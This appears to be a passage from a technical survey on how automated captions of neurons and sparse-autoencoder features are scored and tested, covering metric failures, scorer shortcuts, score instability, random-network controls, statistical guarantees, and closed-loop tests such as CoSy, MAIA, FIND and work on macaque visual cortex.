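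The false alarms that matter most are also unlikely to appear in a small random sample. EleutherAI's example is a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The caption "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a random sample will rarely reveal the error because few passages contain "stop". *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an informal attempt to measure how common such errors are. Language models turned captions of SAE features into regular expressions (exact search patterns for text). About half of the patterns matched their features' activations almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

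One remedy is to choose negative examples that resemble the positive ones. EleutherAI experimented with passages that activate features similar to the one under test. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) turns this idea into a separate score. For each feature, a program finds the features that fire on the most similar sets of texts. A language model then rates how well the caption fits a text for the feature and a text for one of these similar features. The score is how often the feature's own text gets the higher rating. In one set of annotations, 101 features shared the caption "plural nouns", which can't distinguish them even if it is true of all of them and does well on detection.

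Researchers can also state which texts a score applies to. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) defines the detection score as a property of a caption and a specified population of texts. A researcher can then estimate this score from a sample, with a margin of error. This prevents readers from mistaking a score from a balanced test for a score on ordinary text, but it doesn't make rare features any easier to test.

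### Captions that are too broad or too narrow

A good metric should give worse captions lower scores. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 metrics for this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Their first example has six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on pets. Recall is the share of the activating images that fit the caption. Precision is the share of the images fitting the caption that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap score from Network Dissection, calculated here from numbers of images instead of areas.

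| Caption | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The caption "animal" is too broad but has perfect recall, while "dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have perfect precision. Only IoU ranks "pet" above all three. Many studies show people a neuron's top-activating images and ask whether the caption fits. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, this measures only recall, so "animal" would score as well as "pet".

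They then tested the metrics more generally, using labels that record which inputs fit the correct caption. In the missing labels test, they removed about half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a caption that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added random positive labels until there were about twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. They counted how often each change lowered the score by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a metric had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, and to do so for real neurons as well as for idealized ones that matched their concept perfectly. The table gives the results for real neurons in image and language models:

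| Metric | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation on random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
| Correlation on top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |

F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. It passed both tests, as did cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Accuracy failed both, and AUC, another common measure of classifiers, failed the extra labels test.

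Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a neuron fires on one input in 1,000 and a caption fits exactly those inputs, doubling the caption's positive labels adds a false alarm on about one in 1,000 of the other inputs. Balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9995, which is too small a change to count. But half of the predicted firings are wrong, so F1 falls to 0.67 and IoU to 0.5.

The result for correlation matters most for captions of neurons in language models, because OpenAI's simulation score is a correlation. Correlation passes on random inputs but fails on top-and-random ones, where half of the inputs come from the top of the neuron's range and false alarms carry too little weight. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found fairly low F1 scores for captions that OpenAI had scored very highly. But a random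 sample must be large to include enough firings. For a neuron that fires on one passage in 1,000, collecting 50 firings would take about 50,000 passages.

Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons whose role they knew, such as the class outputs of an image classifier, by checking whether each metric scored correct captions above incorrect ones. Correlation on random inputs scored highest, averaging 0.88 where 1 is perfect, while correlation on top-and-random inputs averaged 0.66. Cosine similarity came second, but it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation, a weakness that neither label test detects.

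### Rules that never read the caption

A scorer might also get answers right without using the caption. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random SAE features from a small version of GPT-2. For these runs, Neuronpedia had cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so in 91.3% of passages that activation was on the ninth token, the centre. The software also marked tokens in the non-activating passages, but always at the same positions, which almost never included the centre.

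A rule that classifies a passage as activating whenever its centre token is marked, without using the caption or the text, reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored these captions. A rule that uses only the number of marks reaches 0.969, because non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

Neuronpedia didn't store the marks, so Chen had to infer which version of the software it had used and reconstruct them from the code. If the marks in the non-activating passages were in random positions instead, the centre rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically significant. The counting rule doesn't depend on the marks' positions, so it is more reliable evidence that these tests contain a shortcut.

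Chen found similar problems in the current version of EleutherAI's software. It puts a mark in the same position in every non-activating passage, which allows another simple rule to reach 0.978. It also uses the same random seed to draw the explainer's passages and the test passages, so 10 of the 50 test passages for each feature were also given to the explainer.

OpenAI's simulation data allows a different shortcut. For each neuron, the files list the five top-activating passages first. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 everywhere else gets an average score of 0.227 on a sample of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. GPT-4 didn't see this order, so it couldn't have used this shortcut. But the rule shows that a simulator can score relatively well by identifying which passages activate the neuron, without identifying which tokens within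 them do.

This doesn't prove that real scorers use the shortcuts. For each of three language models, Chen could find only 16 fuzzing examples in which the centre rule gave the wrong answer. In 11 of these, the feature was active but the centre token was unmarked, and the models correctly accepted nine or ten. In the other five, the centre token was marked but the feature was inactive, and the models correctly rejected all five. The models therefore rarely followed the centre cue, but 16 examples is a very small sample. Whether they counted marks is less clear, because they tended to be more accurate on features where counting also worked well.

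Chen also built a test without the position cue, by cutting 64-token passages from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. As a control, Chen shuffled the captions so that features got each other's. Across 49 features, the average simulation scores were:

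| What makes the predictions | Score |
|---|---|
| Jev with the real caption | 0.331 |
| Jev with a shuffled caption | 0.013 |
| The best rule based on position | 0.015 |
| A rule given each passage's true average activation | 0.166 |

The real captions beat every rule, including one that had access to true activations. The open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194 with the real captions and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so captions contain information about activations that language models can use. A score is hard to interpret without the shuffled-caption control, which takes so little compute that any evaluation can include it.

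Shortcuts can inflate scores without changing which captions rank highest. Jev's average score was higher on Neuronpedia's centred passages (0.478) than on the new ones (0.331), though the two sets also differed in length and in their share of activating passages. The two feature rankings were fairly similar (rank correlation 0.73). Chen found no proof that the shortcut changes the rankings, but the test covered only one scorer and 49 features.

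A model trained on passages with shortcuts is more likely to rely on them. Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's centred passages, and it lost 63% of its score on the new passages. The same model trained without captions reached 83% of the captioned version's score on centred passages, so the scorer had apparently learned mostly how the passages were cut and which tokens tend to activate features in general.

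### How much scores change between runs

Researchers often use average caption scores to decide which type of SAE is easiest to interpret. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores are stable enough for this. They used SAEs from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features per experiment. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured whether features kept their scores relative to one another.

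Their measure, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature gets the same score each time, and around 0 if a feature's first score reveals nothing about its second. Van der Ben and colleagues count anything below 0.5 as poor. The table gives the result for Pythia first and then for Apertus:

| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
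|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the caption | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depended on how a caption was phrased, but drawing new examples from the same texts changed the simulation scores greatly. For both simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Detection was the most stable test overall. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, and its scores changed considerably even when a caption was only reworded.

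Some of the instability in scores across collections of texts may reflect real differences between the collections. For example, a feature for programming terms could correctly score well on GitHub code and poorly on Wikipedia. But the scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text, and differences between collections can't explain why scores changed between samples from a single collection.

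Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did, for every metric and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues compared only three types, and others might differ more. But when two papers report slightly different scores for their SAEs, the difference could easily come from the examples each team drew.

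Averages over many features were much steadier. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts. The instability is therefore a bigger problem when researchers pick out the best-captioned features for closer study than when they measure how well captions work on average.

Chen's rankings were far more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between two quite different sets of passages. Chen used a different model and scorer from Van der Ben and colleagues and kept the captions fixed, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters. Van der Ben and colleagues also tested only whether scores are repeatable, and a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing.

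### Random networks and the dead salmon

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, scored captions for trained networks and for networks that had learned nothing. To make the untrained networks, they took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on the activations of the original and random models, had Llama-3.1-70B caption 100 features from each SAE, and scored the captions mainly by fuzzing.

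For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest models, and earlier work on a one-layer model had also found a clear difference. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random numbers in place of each token's embedding, with new numbers every time the token appeared. The scores then fell nearly to chance, so the test can give low scores when there is nothing to describe.

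The captions for the random models may well be correct. A random network still turns the token "stop" into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires on "stop", and the caption "the word 'stop'" will predict it well. Consistent with this, Heap and colleagues found that features from random models usually fired on just one or a few different tokens, in late layers as well as early ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as features for more abstract concepts would. The caption scores didn't reflect this difference.

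So a high score can show that a caption describes a feature without showing that training produced the feature. Heap and colleagues claim only that average caption scores can't establish that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. Their experiment covered SAE features, and a single neuron in a random network might be much harder to caption.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that results like this should change how the whole field tests its claims. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested a huge number of locations in the brain, without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose signals seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. If 1,000 locations have nothing to do with the photographs, about 50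 will still pass a test that allows a 5% chance of error.

The paper repeats the demonstration with a BERT model whose weights are random. Several of the model's activation patterns correlate "significantly" with whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. These correlations would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, and neither would the salmon's. The correction doesn't help when a result is far better than chance but no better than a random network's, as in Heap and colleagues' experiment, because the pattern is real and only its interpretation is wrong.

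The proposed solution is to compare each finding with the result of the same analysis on a network with random weights, a network with one block of layers reset, shuffled labels, or a partly trained version of the model. If a caption also scores well on a random network, training may have contributed little to the score. If a shuffled caption scores as well as the real one, the score doesn't depend on the caption. Such tests can require little computation. With 20 random versions, the probability that the real result beats them all by chance is 1 in 21, just under 5%.

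The paper also notes that several incompatible explanations may fit the same data, a problem these comparisons can't solve. For the neuron in the first section's example, if few test passages fit only one of the captions "reinforcement learning" and "the word 'policy'", both captions will beat a random network, and neither will clearly beat the other. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that remain possible in such cases.

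It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. The exemption covers a common use of captions, searching a large model for neurons worth studying. A false lead there wastes some time, and later experiments may expose it. The exemption doesn't cover a claim that a model encodes a concept because one of its neurons has a high-scoring caption.

### Statistical guarantees

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a score from a limited sample can be from the true score. They treat captioning as the reverse of machine learning, because it involves searching for a concept that matches a given neuron rather than a network that matches a given human concept, such as "cat". Standard results about learning from limited data therefore apply to captioning too.

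Their first guarantee makes two assumptions: the captions come from a finite list C, and the n test inputs are independent random samples from the population of interest. For accuracy, the guarantee is that with probability at least 1 − δ, every caption's measured score is within

r = √[log(2|C|/δ) / 2n]

of its true score, where |C| is the number of captions on the list. With 1,000 captions, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023. The caption with the highest measured score is then at most 2r, or 0.046, worse than the best caption on the list. A longer list requires a larger margin because it contains more captions that could do well by luck, but the logarithm keeps the increase small.

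The margin depends strongly on the metric. For AUC, the formula also divides by ρ(1 − ρ) inside the square root, where ρ is the share of inputs that fit the concept. If one input in 1,000 fits, the margin in the same example grows to 0.73, which is too wide to be useful for a score between 0 and 1. For IoU, only inputs that activate the neuron or fit the concept count towards n. If there are 500 of these, the margin is about 0.10.

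Accuracy therefore has the tightest guarantee, but it failed both of the label tests described above. A caption that fits no inputs is 99.9% accurate for a neuron that fires on one input in 1,000. The guarantee ensures that the measured accuracy is close to the true accuracy, but the true accuracy is a poor measure of the caption's quality in this case. IoU is a better choice, despite its wider margin.

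The second guarantee concerns whether a different sample would have led to a different caption. A program draws 100 new samples from the test inputs, allowing repeats, and finds the best caption for each. It then collects these captions into a set, starting with the most frequent, until they account for at least 95 of the 100 samples. If the best caption for a neuron is "dog" in 60 samples, "fur" in 36 and "carpet" in four, the set contains "dog" and "fur". Yan and colleagues derive a lower limit on the probability that this set contains the right concept.

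This guarantee also requires that the right concept is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other concept's by some fixed margin. Both assumptions are doubtful for a polysemantic neuron, which may have no single right concept, or two that fit equally well. The proof also appears to treat the 100 results as independent, although they all come from the same inputs. The exact probability is questionable, but the set is still useful as a rough guide to how much a caption depends on the sample.

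Yan and colleagues developed their theory for image models and captions from a fixed list. Researchers could extend it to free-text captions by treating the explainer's attempts as the list, provided they score those attempts on inputs that weren't used to write them. With 25 attempts and 10,000 inputs, the margin of error for accuracy would be about 0.019. But the guarantee would apply only to comparisons among those 25 captions, all of which could be wrong. Top-and-random sampling would also violate the theory's assumption of random inputs, at least for claims about ordinary text.

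The theory also doesn't protect against misleading data. Yan and colleagues imagine a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, with a neuron that supposedly detects cloudy areas in the lungs but really responds to markings added by a particular hospital. If nearly all the cloudy X-rays in the test data came from that hospital, the caption "cloudy lungs" would get a high score. More X-rays from the same source would make the estimate of that score more precise, but they wouldn't expose the mistake. Exposing it would take X-rays that have the markings but show clear lungs.

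## Testing captions with new inputs made from them

Researchers can also use a caption to make inputs that their dataset lacks. A text-to-image model generates new images from the caption, and the researchers compare the neuron's activations on these images with its activations on control images chosen without regard to the caption. If the caption is right, the new images should activate the neuron more. This is a closed-loop test, because it goes from the neuron to a caption and back to the neuron. Unlike optimized images, which are made using the neuron's gradient, the new images are made from the caption alone.

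For language models, the new inputs are texts. The company Goodfire has tested captions with texts written to fit them. The misleading Neuronpedia caption found by Graham and colleagues failed this kind of test.

### CoSy

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned the test into a standard procedure for image networks. For each caption, the generator Stable Diffusion XL makes 50 images, usually from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the caption. The control images are ordinary photographs from the validation set of the data on which the network was trained. CoSy averages the neuron's activation over each whole image, then compares the n control activations a with the m activations b on the new images in two ways:

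AUC = (number of pairs with a < b) / (n · m)

MAD = (b̄ − ā) / s

AUC is the chance that a random image made from the caption activates the neuron more than a random control image, so a useless caption would score 0.5. MAD, the mean activation difference, is the difference between the neuron's average activations on the two sets of images, divided by the standard deviation s of the control activations.

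Suppose the control activations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and the caption-made images produce 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5. The caption-made image has the higher activation in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The averages are 0.425 and 0.9, and the standard deviation of the control activations is about 0.40, so the MAD is (0.9 − 0.425)/0.40, or about 1.2. If the highest activation were 15 instead of 1.5, the AUC would stay the same but the MAD would rise to about 12. A single extreme image can therefore produce a high MAD, while the AUC depends only on which image in each pair has the higher activation, not on the size of the difference.

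Kopf and colleagues checked the procedure on class outputs, whose correct captions are the names of the classes. Across four networks, correct captions had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random captions between 0.44 and 0.49. The MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for correct captions and close to 0 for random ones. Generated images activated the class outputs about as strongly as photographs of the same class, or slightly more. Asking for a painting in the prompt made the images less like photographs, and for scenes, "photo of" worked better than asking for a close-up.

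These checks are fairly easy to pass, because image generators can draw a coffee mug and a random caption is usually very wrong. It is harder to separate the right caption from one that is nearly right. For the neuron in the previous section that fires on pets, images made from either "dog" or "pet" would all activate it. Both captions would get an AUC near 1, because few of the control photographs show cats. The test mostly measures precision, so a caption that is too narrow can still score well. A caption that is too broad, such as "animal", should get a lower CoSy score than "pet", unless the generator mostly draws dogs when asked for an animal.

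### How captioning methods rank

Kopf and colleagues then compared three captioning methods on neurons near the end of six networks, with 50 random neurons from each. Besides MILAN, they tested CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to choose from a list of about 20,000 common words, and INVERT, which chooses the label from an annotated dataset that best separates activating images from the rest. The average AUCs were:

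| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, objects | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, objects | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, objects | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, objects | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, scenes | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, scenes | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

By AUC, INVERT comes first or ties for first on five of the six networks, but it also chooses its labels by AUC, so this measure favours it. By MAD, CLIP-Dissect is ahead on every network except ViT-B/16. A similar concern applies to the captioning method in *LINE* (2026). The method generates images of concepts itself, much as CoSy does, so a high CoSy score may partly reflect that resemblance.

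MILAN does little better than chance. Some of its captions, such as "nothing" and "similar patterns", are uninformative. Others, such as "white areas", could be correct even though a text-to-image model has trouble drawing them. Kopf and colleagues reply that a good caption should be understandable to people anyway. That is a fair objection to "similar patterns", but anybody can understand "white areas", so a low score may be due to the text-to-image model rather than the caption. Kopf and colleagues also found that all methods did worse in the early layers of ResNet18. The same doubt applies there, because neurons in those layers tend to detect simple patterns that are hard to put into a prompt.

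### Choosing among candidate captions

Describe-and-Dissect, Bai and colleagues' method, uses a closed-loop test to choose among five candidate captions rather than to grade a finished one. Stable Diffusion makes ten images from each candidate, and the program ranks all 50 by how strongly they activate the neuron. It then averages the squared ranks of each candidate's five highest-ranked images and chooses the caption with the lowest average.

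Suppose one candidate's best images rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and another's rank 5 to 9. The first has the better average rank (6 against 7), but the second has the better average squared rank (51 against 86). Squaring favours a candidate whose images all rank fairly well over one with four excellent images and a poor one. The program combines this ranking with a CLIP-based measure of how closely each candidate's images resemble the neuron's top-activating images. The similarity measure counts against a candidate whose images activate the neuron but look nothing like the photographs that led to the caption.

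The selection step improved the captions slightly. For 200 neurons from ResNet-50, people rated the first candidate 3.84 out of 5 on average and the selected one 3.97. Ratings did not improve in the first layer, perhaps because the candidates there were similar. For one neuron in the second layer, the selection step replaced "visual elements" with "colorful festive settings". Other captioning methods could add the same step, but it would require generating dozens of images per neuron.

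### MAIA

In Describe-and-Dissect, a caption can win or lose, but the results never lead to a new caption. MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, can go back and revise. It is an agent built on GPT-4V, a model from OpenAI that processes images and text, and it runs experiments by writing short Python programs:

1. MAIA usually starts by looking up the 15 photographs that most activate the neuron, with the activating regions highlighted.
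2. It writes a list of hypotheses about what the neuron detects, at different levels of generality.
3. It tests them by having Stable Diffusion generate new images, or by having an editing model called InstructPix2Pix change something in an image. For example, it can put a bow tie on a pet and on a child, or give a horse the horns of an antelope.
4. It reads the activations, revises the list and designs another experiment. When it is confident, it writes a final caption.

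MAIA can also ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing of the hypotheses, to describe what the images have in common.

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision networks. Eight interpretability researchers captioned a quarter of the neurons using the same tools as MAIA. To compare the captions, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that fit each caption and seven unrelated ones, and the prompts for captions from MAIA, MILAN and the researchers went into one pool. For each caption, another copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts from the pool that fit best and the seven that fit worst, and DALL-E 3 generated images from them.

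The pool makes the test harder for captions that are too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, and one method writes only "trains". If another method's caption mentions dogs, the pool will contain prompts about dogs. The "trains" caption may count these as unrelated, and the neuron will activate on them anyway. But this works only if at least one of the methods has noticed the dogs. These were the average activations on the best-fitting images:

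| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA beats MILAN on all three networks and comes close to the experts on two, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is much less clear. On ResNet-152, the unrelated images produced an average activation of 1.33 for MAIA and 1.14 for CLIP-Dissect, so the gap between fitting and unrelated images was slightly larger for CLIP-Dissect (2.23 against 2.17). CLIP-Dissect also had the larger gap on the CLIP network. MAIA's experiments gave it a clear advantage over CLIP-Dissect, which picks words from a list, only on DINO.

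In a separate study, people read a caption and chose which of four sets of ordinary photographs strongly activated the neuron, so guessing would give 25%. For ResNet-152, they were right 66% of the time with MILAN's captions, 79% with MAIA's and 85% with experts'. The order was the same for the other two networks, and the experts' lead over MAIA was largest on DINO (81% against 67%).

None of these neurons has a known correct caption, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial neurons. Each uses an object detector that searches an image for whatever a text prompt names, and its activation is the detector's confidence. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as a truck or a train, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Judges saw the correct caption and two others, and chose which of the two matched it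 better. They preferred MAIA's caption to MILAN's in 73% of trials, and to an expert's in 53%.

These percentages are only relative, since a judge can prefer one of two wrong captions. The artificial neurons are also simpler than many real ones. The detector can't imitate a neuron that responds to edges, or to the pattern that flower petals share with bicycle wheels.

MAIA also made mistakes that a careful experimenter would avoid. In one case, it generated an underwater scene that activated the neuron more than any photograph had, and immediately settled on a caption about that scene. Other errors occurred because the image tools produced images that didn't match the instructions. GPT-4V is now old, but researchers still use MAIA's design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapted it to newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in *AnyBottle*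 (2026) a MAIA agent has 25 rounds of experiments before it must choose a label.

### FIND

MAIA's developers had earlier built *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a much larger set of problems with known answers. It contains more than 2,000 functions that an agent can run but not look inside. Most work on numbers or strings of letters. The ones most like neurons take a word and return a number near 1 if the word is associated with a certain concept, and near 0 otherwise.

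For one of these functions, the concept was road transport. An agent based on GPT-4 first tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" got a high value (0.98). It then tried other vehicles. "Bus" also got 0.98, but "bicycle" got 0.41, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost 0. The agent concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. This is slightly too broad, because trains also run on the ground and "train" got a low value.

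Overall, this agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Schwettmann and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with a fixed set of ten inputs, two related to the function and eight unrelated, either instead of its own experiments or as a starting point for them. The success rates for two types of function were:

| What GPT-4 had to go on | Concepts, such as road transport | Relations, such as country to capital |
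|---|---|---|
| Its own experiments | 56% | 78% |
| The fixed examples | 89% | 74% |
| Both | 89% | 92% |

For functions that represent concepts, two good examples helped more than all the agent's experiments. The agent tended to begin with simple words like "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function for arachnids or *The New York Times*. Top-activating examples are a good source of hypotheses that an agent might not otherwise think to test. Experiments helped more with functions that represent relations, some of which had exceptions. One such function returned a country's capital unless the country was in South America.

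FIND also shows how much a success rate depends on the test. When a language model read GPT-4's description of a string function and chose which of three input–output pairs matched it, it chose correctly 82% of the time. When GPT-4 had to write code that reproduced the function's outputs exactly, it succeeded 23% of the time. A description can therefore be good enough to identify the right example among three without accurately specifying what the function does. Current models are far ahead of GPT-4 and would probably do better on both tests, but a lenient test would still hide small errors.

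### Neurons in the macaque visual cortex

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tried the closed-loop test on biological neurons. They studied 438 neurons in macaque V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate stage. V1 is a useful check because neuroscientists already know that its neurons respond to edges at particular angles and to fine or coarse patterns.

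All the responses to the new images were predictions from a "digital twin", a computer model of each neuron that had learned to predict its recorded responses to natural images. The monkeys never saw the new images. Lad and colleagues kept only neurons whose responses the model predicted reasonably well (a correlation above 0.4), so the results cover only 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 and 52% in V4.

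The researchers ran 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet through the model and took the 15 that activated each neuron most. For neurons that are active even without a preferred image, they also took the 15 that activated the neuron least, since these may show what suppresses it. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro model described each photograph in a detailed paragraph. It then read the 15 paragraphs, without the photographs, and wrote a caption of the features they shared. It wrote 15 prompts from each caption, and Google's Imagen 4.0 made an image from each prompt.

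Captions often failed to specify where a feature should be, or at what angle. A program therefore rotated each new image through all angles, shifted and resized it slightly, and kept the version with the most extreme predicted response. Random photographs went through the same search as a control. The table gives the percentage of neurons that reached each threshold, measured against the responses to all 1.2 million photographs:

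| Area and aim | Threshold | Images from captions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activate | above the 95th percentile | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| | above the 99th | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V1, activate | above the 95th | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| | above the 99th | 80.6 | 0.7 |
| V4, suppress | below the 5th | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| | below the 1st | 78.9 | 0.0 |
| V1, suppress | below the 5th | 56.6 | 23.5 |
| | below the 1st | 47.8 | 4.0 |

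The V1 captions described edges, angles and contrast, although nobody had told Gemini that these mattered. The V4 captions described combinations of shape, colour and texture, such as a dark, glossy, eye-like form.

The gap between the last two columns probably overstates the captions' advantage. A neuron counts as a success if the best of its generated images passes the threshold. By definition, 5% of the photographs lie above the 95th percentile, so at least one of 15 random photographs should pass it 54% of the time, even without rotating any of them. The reported 8.8% is far too low to be a best-of-15 rate. The result at the 99th percentile is more convincing, because 15 random photographs would reach it only about 14% of the time, or perhaps somewhat more often with the search, and the captions did far better than that.

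This also makes the weak result for suppression in V1 look weaker. At the 5th percentile, the captions' 56.6% is about what 15 random photographs would achieve, but at the 1st percentile their 47.8% is clearly better. Lad and colleagues suggest that many different images fail to excite a V1 neuron, so one caption may not cover them all. Language may also be too imprecise to specify exact angles and spacings, or the image generator may draw them badly. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

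A generated image can pass the top 1% threshold and still activate the neuron much less than the 15 photographs behind the caption, because the top 1% of 1.2 million photographs is 12,000 images. Gemini, Imagen and the model of V4 also learned from data that overlap heavily with ImageNet, so their outputs may match on familiar photographs in ways that the responses of real neurons would not. The random photographs share some of this bias and still did much worse. Only recordings from monkeys looking at the new images would show whether real neurons respond as the model predicts.

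Lad and colleagues also compared the similarity of captions with the similarity of activity patterns for every pair of neurons. The two correlated moderately in V4 (0.36) and less in V1 (0.23), but hardly at all when the researchers shuffled the neurons. So the captions preserve some of the relations between neurons but lose much of the detail.

### Which part of the image did the work

A successful closed-loop test shows that images generated from a caption can activate the neuron, but other things may activate it too. A neuron that responds to both trains and dogs passes the test with the caption "trains", and the snow-and-skiing neuron that also responds to dog-like animals would pass with "snow". Finding what a caption leaves out requires inputs that it doesn't suggest, such as a large random sample or prompts from another method.

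A successful test also does not show which part of the image activated the neuron. Hernandez and colleagues found a neuron that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. If its caption were "sheep" and the generator drew sheep in a meadow, the neuron would activate strongly on all 50 images. The caption would get an excellent score, although the neuron would not respond to a sheep on a beach.

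Matched images can expose the error. The researcher takes one image, changes a single attribute and leaves everything else as it was. With invented activations, the results might be:

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| Tractor | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Replacing the grass lowers the activation from 8.0 to 0.9, and replacing the sheep has a similar effect, so the neuron responds strongly only when both are present. Replacing the sheep with cows would show whether the animal has to be a sheep. Comparing the sheep images with random photographs could not have shown any of this, because random photographs differ from them in hundreds of ways at once.

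MAIA can run this kind of experiment. Rott Shaham and colleagues used it on a network they had trained to recognize four breeds of dog from images in which each breed usually appeared against one type of background. The network's accuracy was 73.1% on test images with the backgrounds switched. The researchers had MAIA examine 50 informative neurons and pick those that responded to a breed regardless of background. A simple classifier that used only the 22 neurons MAIA picked reached 83.7%, although it was trained on the same misleading images. With 23 neurons picked using MILAN's captions, accuracy was 78.6%, and with all 50 it was 77.9%. Top-activating photographs could hardly have shown whether a neuron responded to breed or background, since the two nearly always appeared together.

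This test works only if the edits are accurate. InstructPix2Pix sometimes left the object in place, changed the wrong one or altered most of the picture. It did better with replacements than with removals, so Rott Shaham and colleagues told MAIA to prompt for "a plain shirt" instead of no bow tie. But a replacement brings in something new, which may affect the neuron too. Trying several replacements helps, as does making an edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing the colour of the sky. If that edit moves the activation as much as replacing the grass did, the editing itself may have caused the change.

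## Testing captions by changing the neuron

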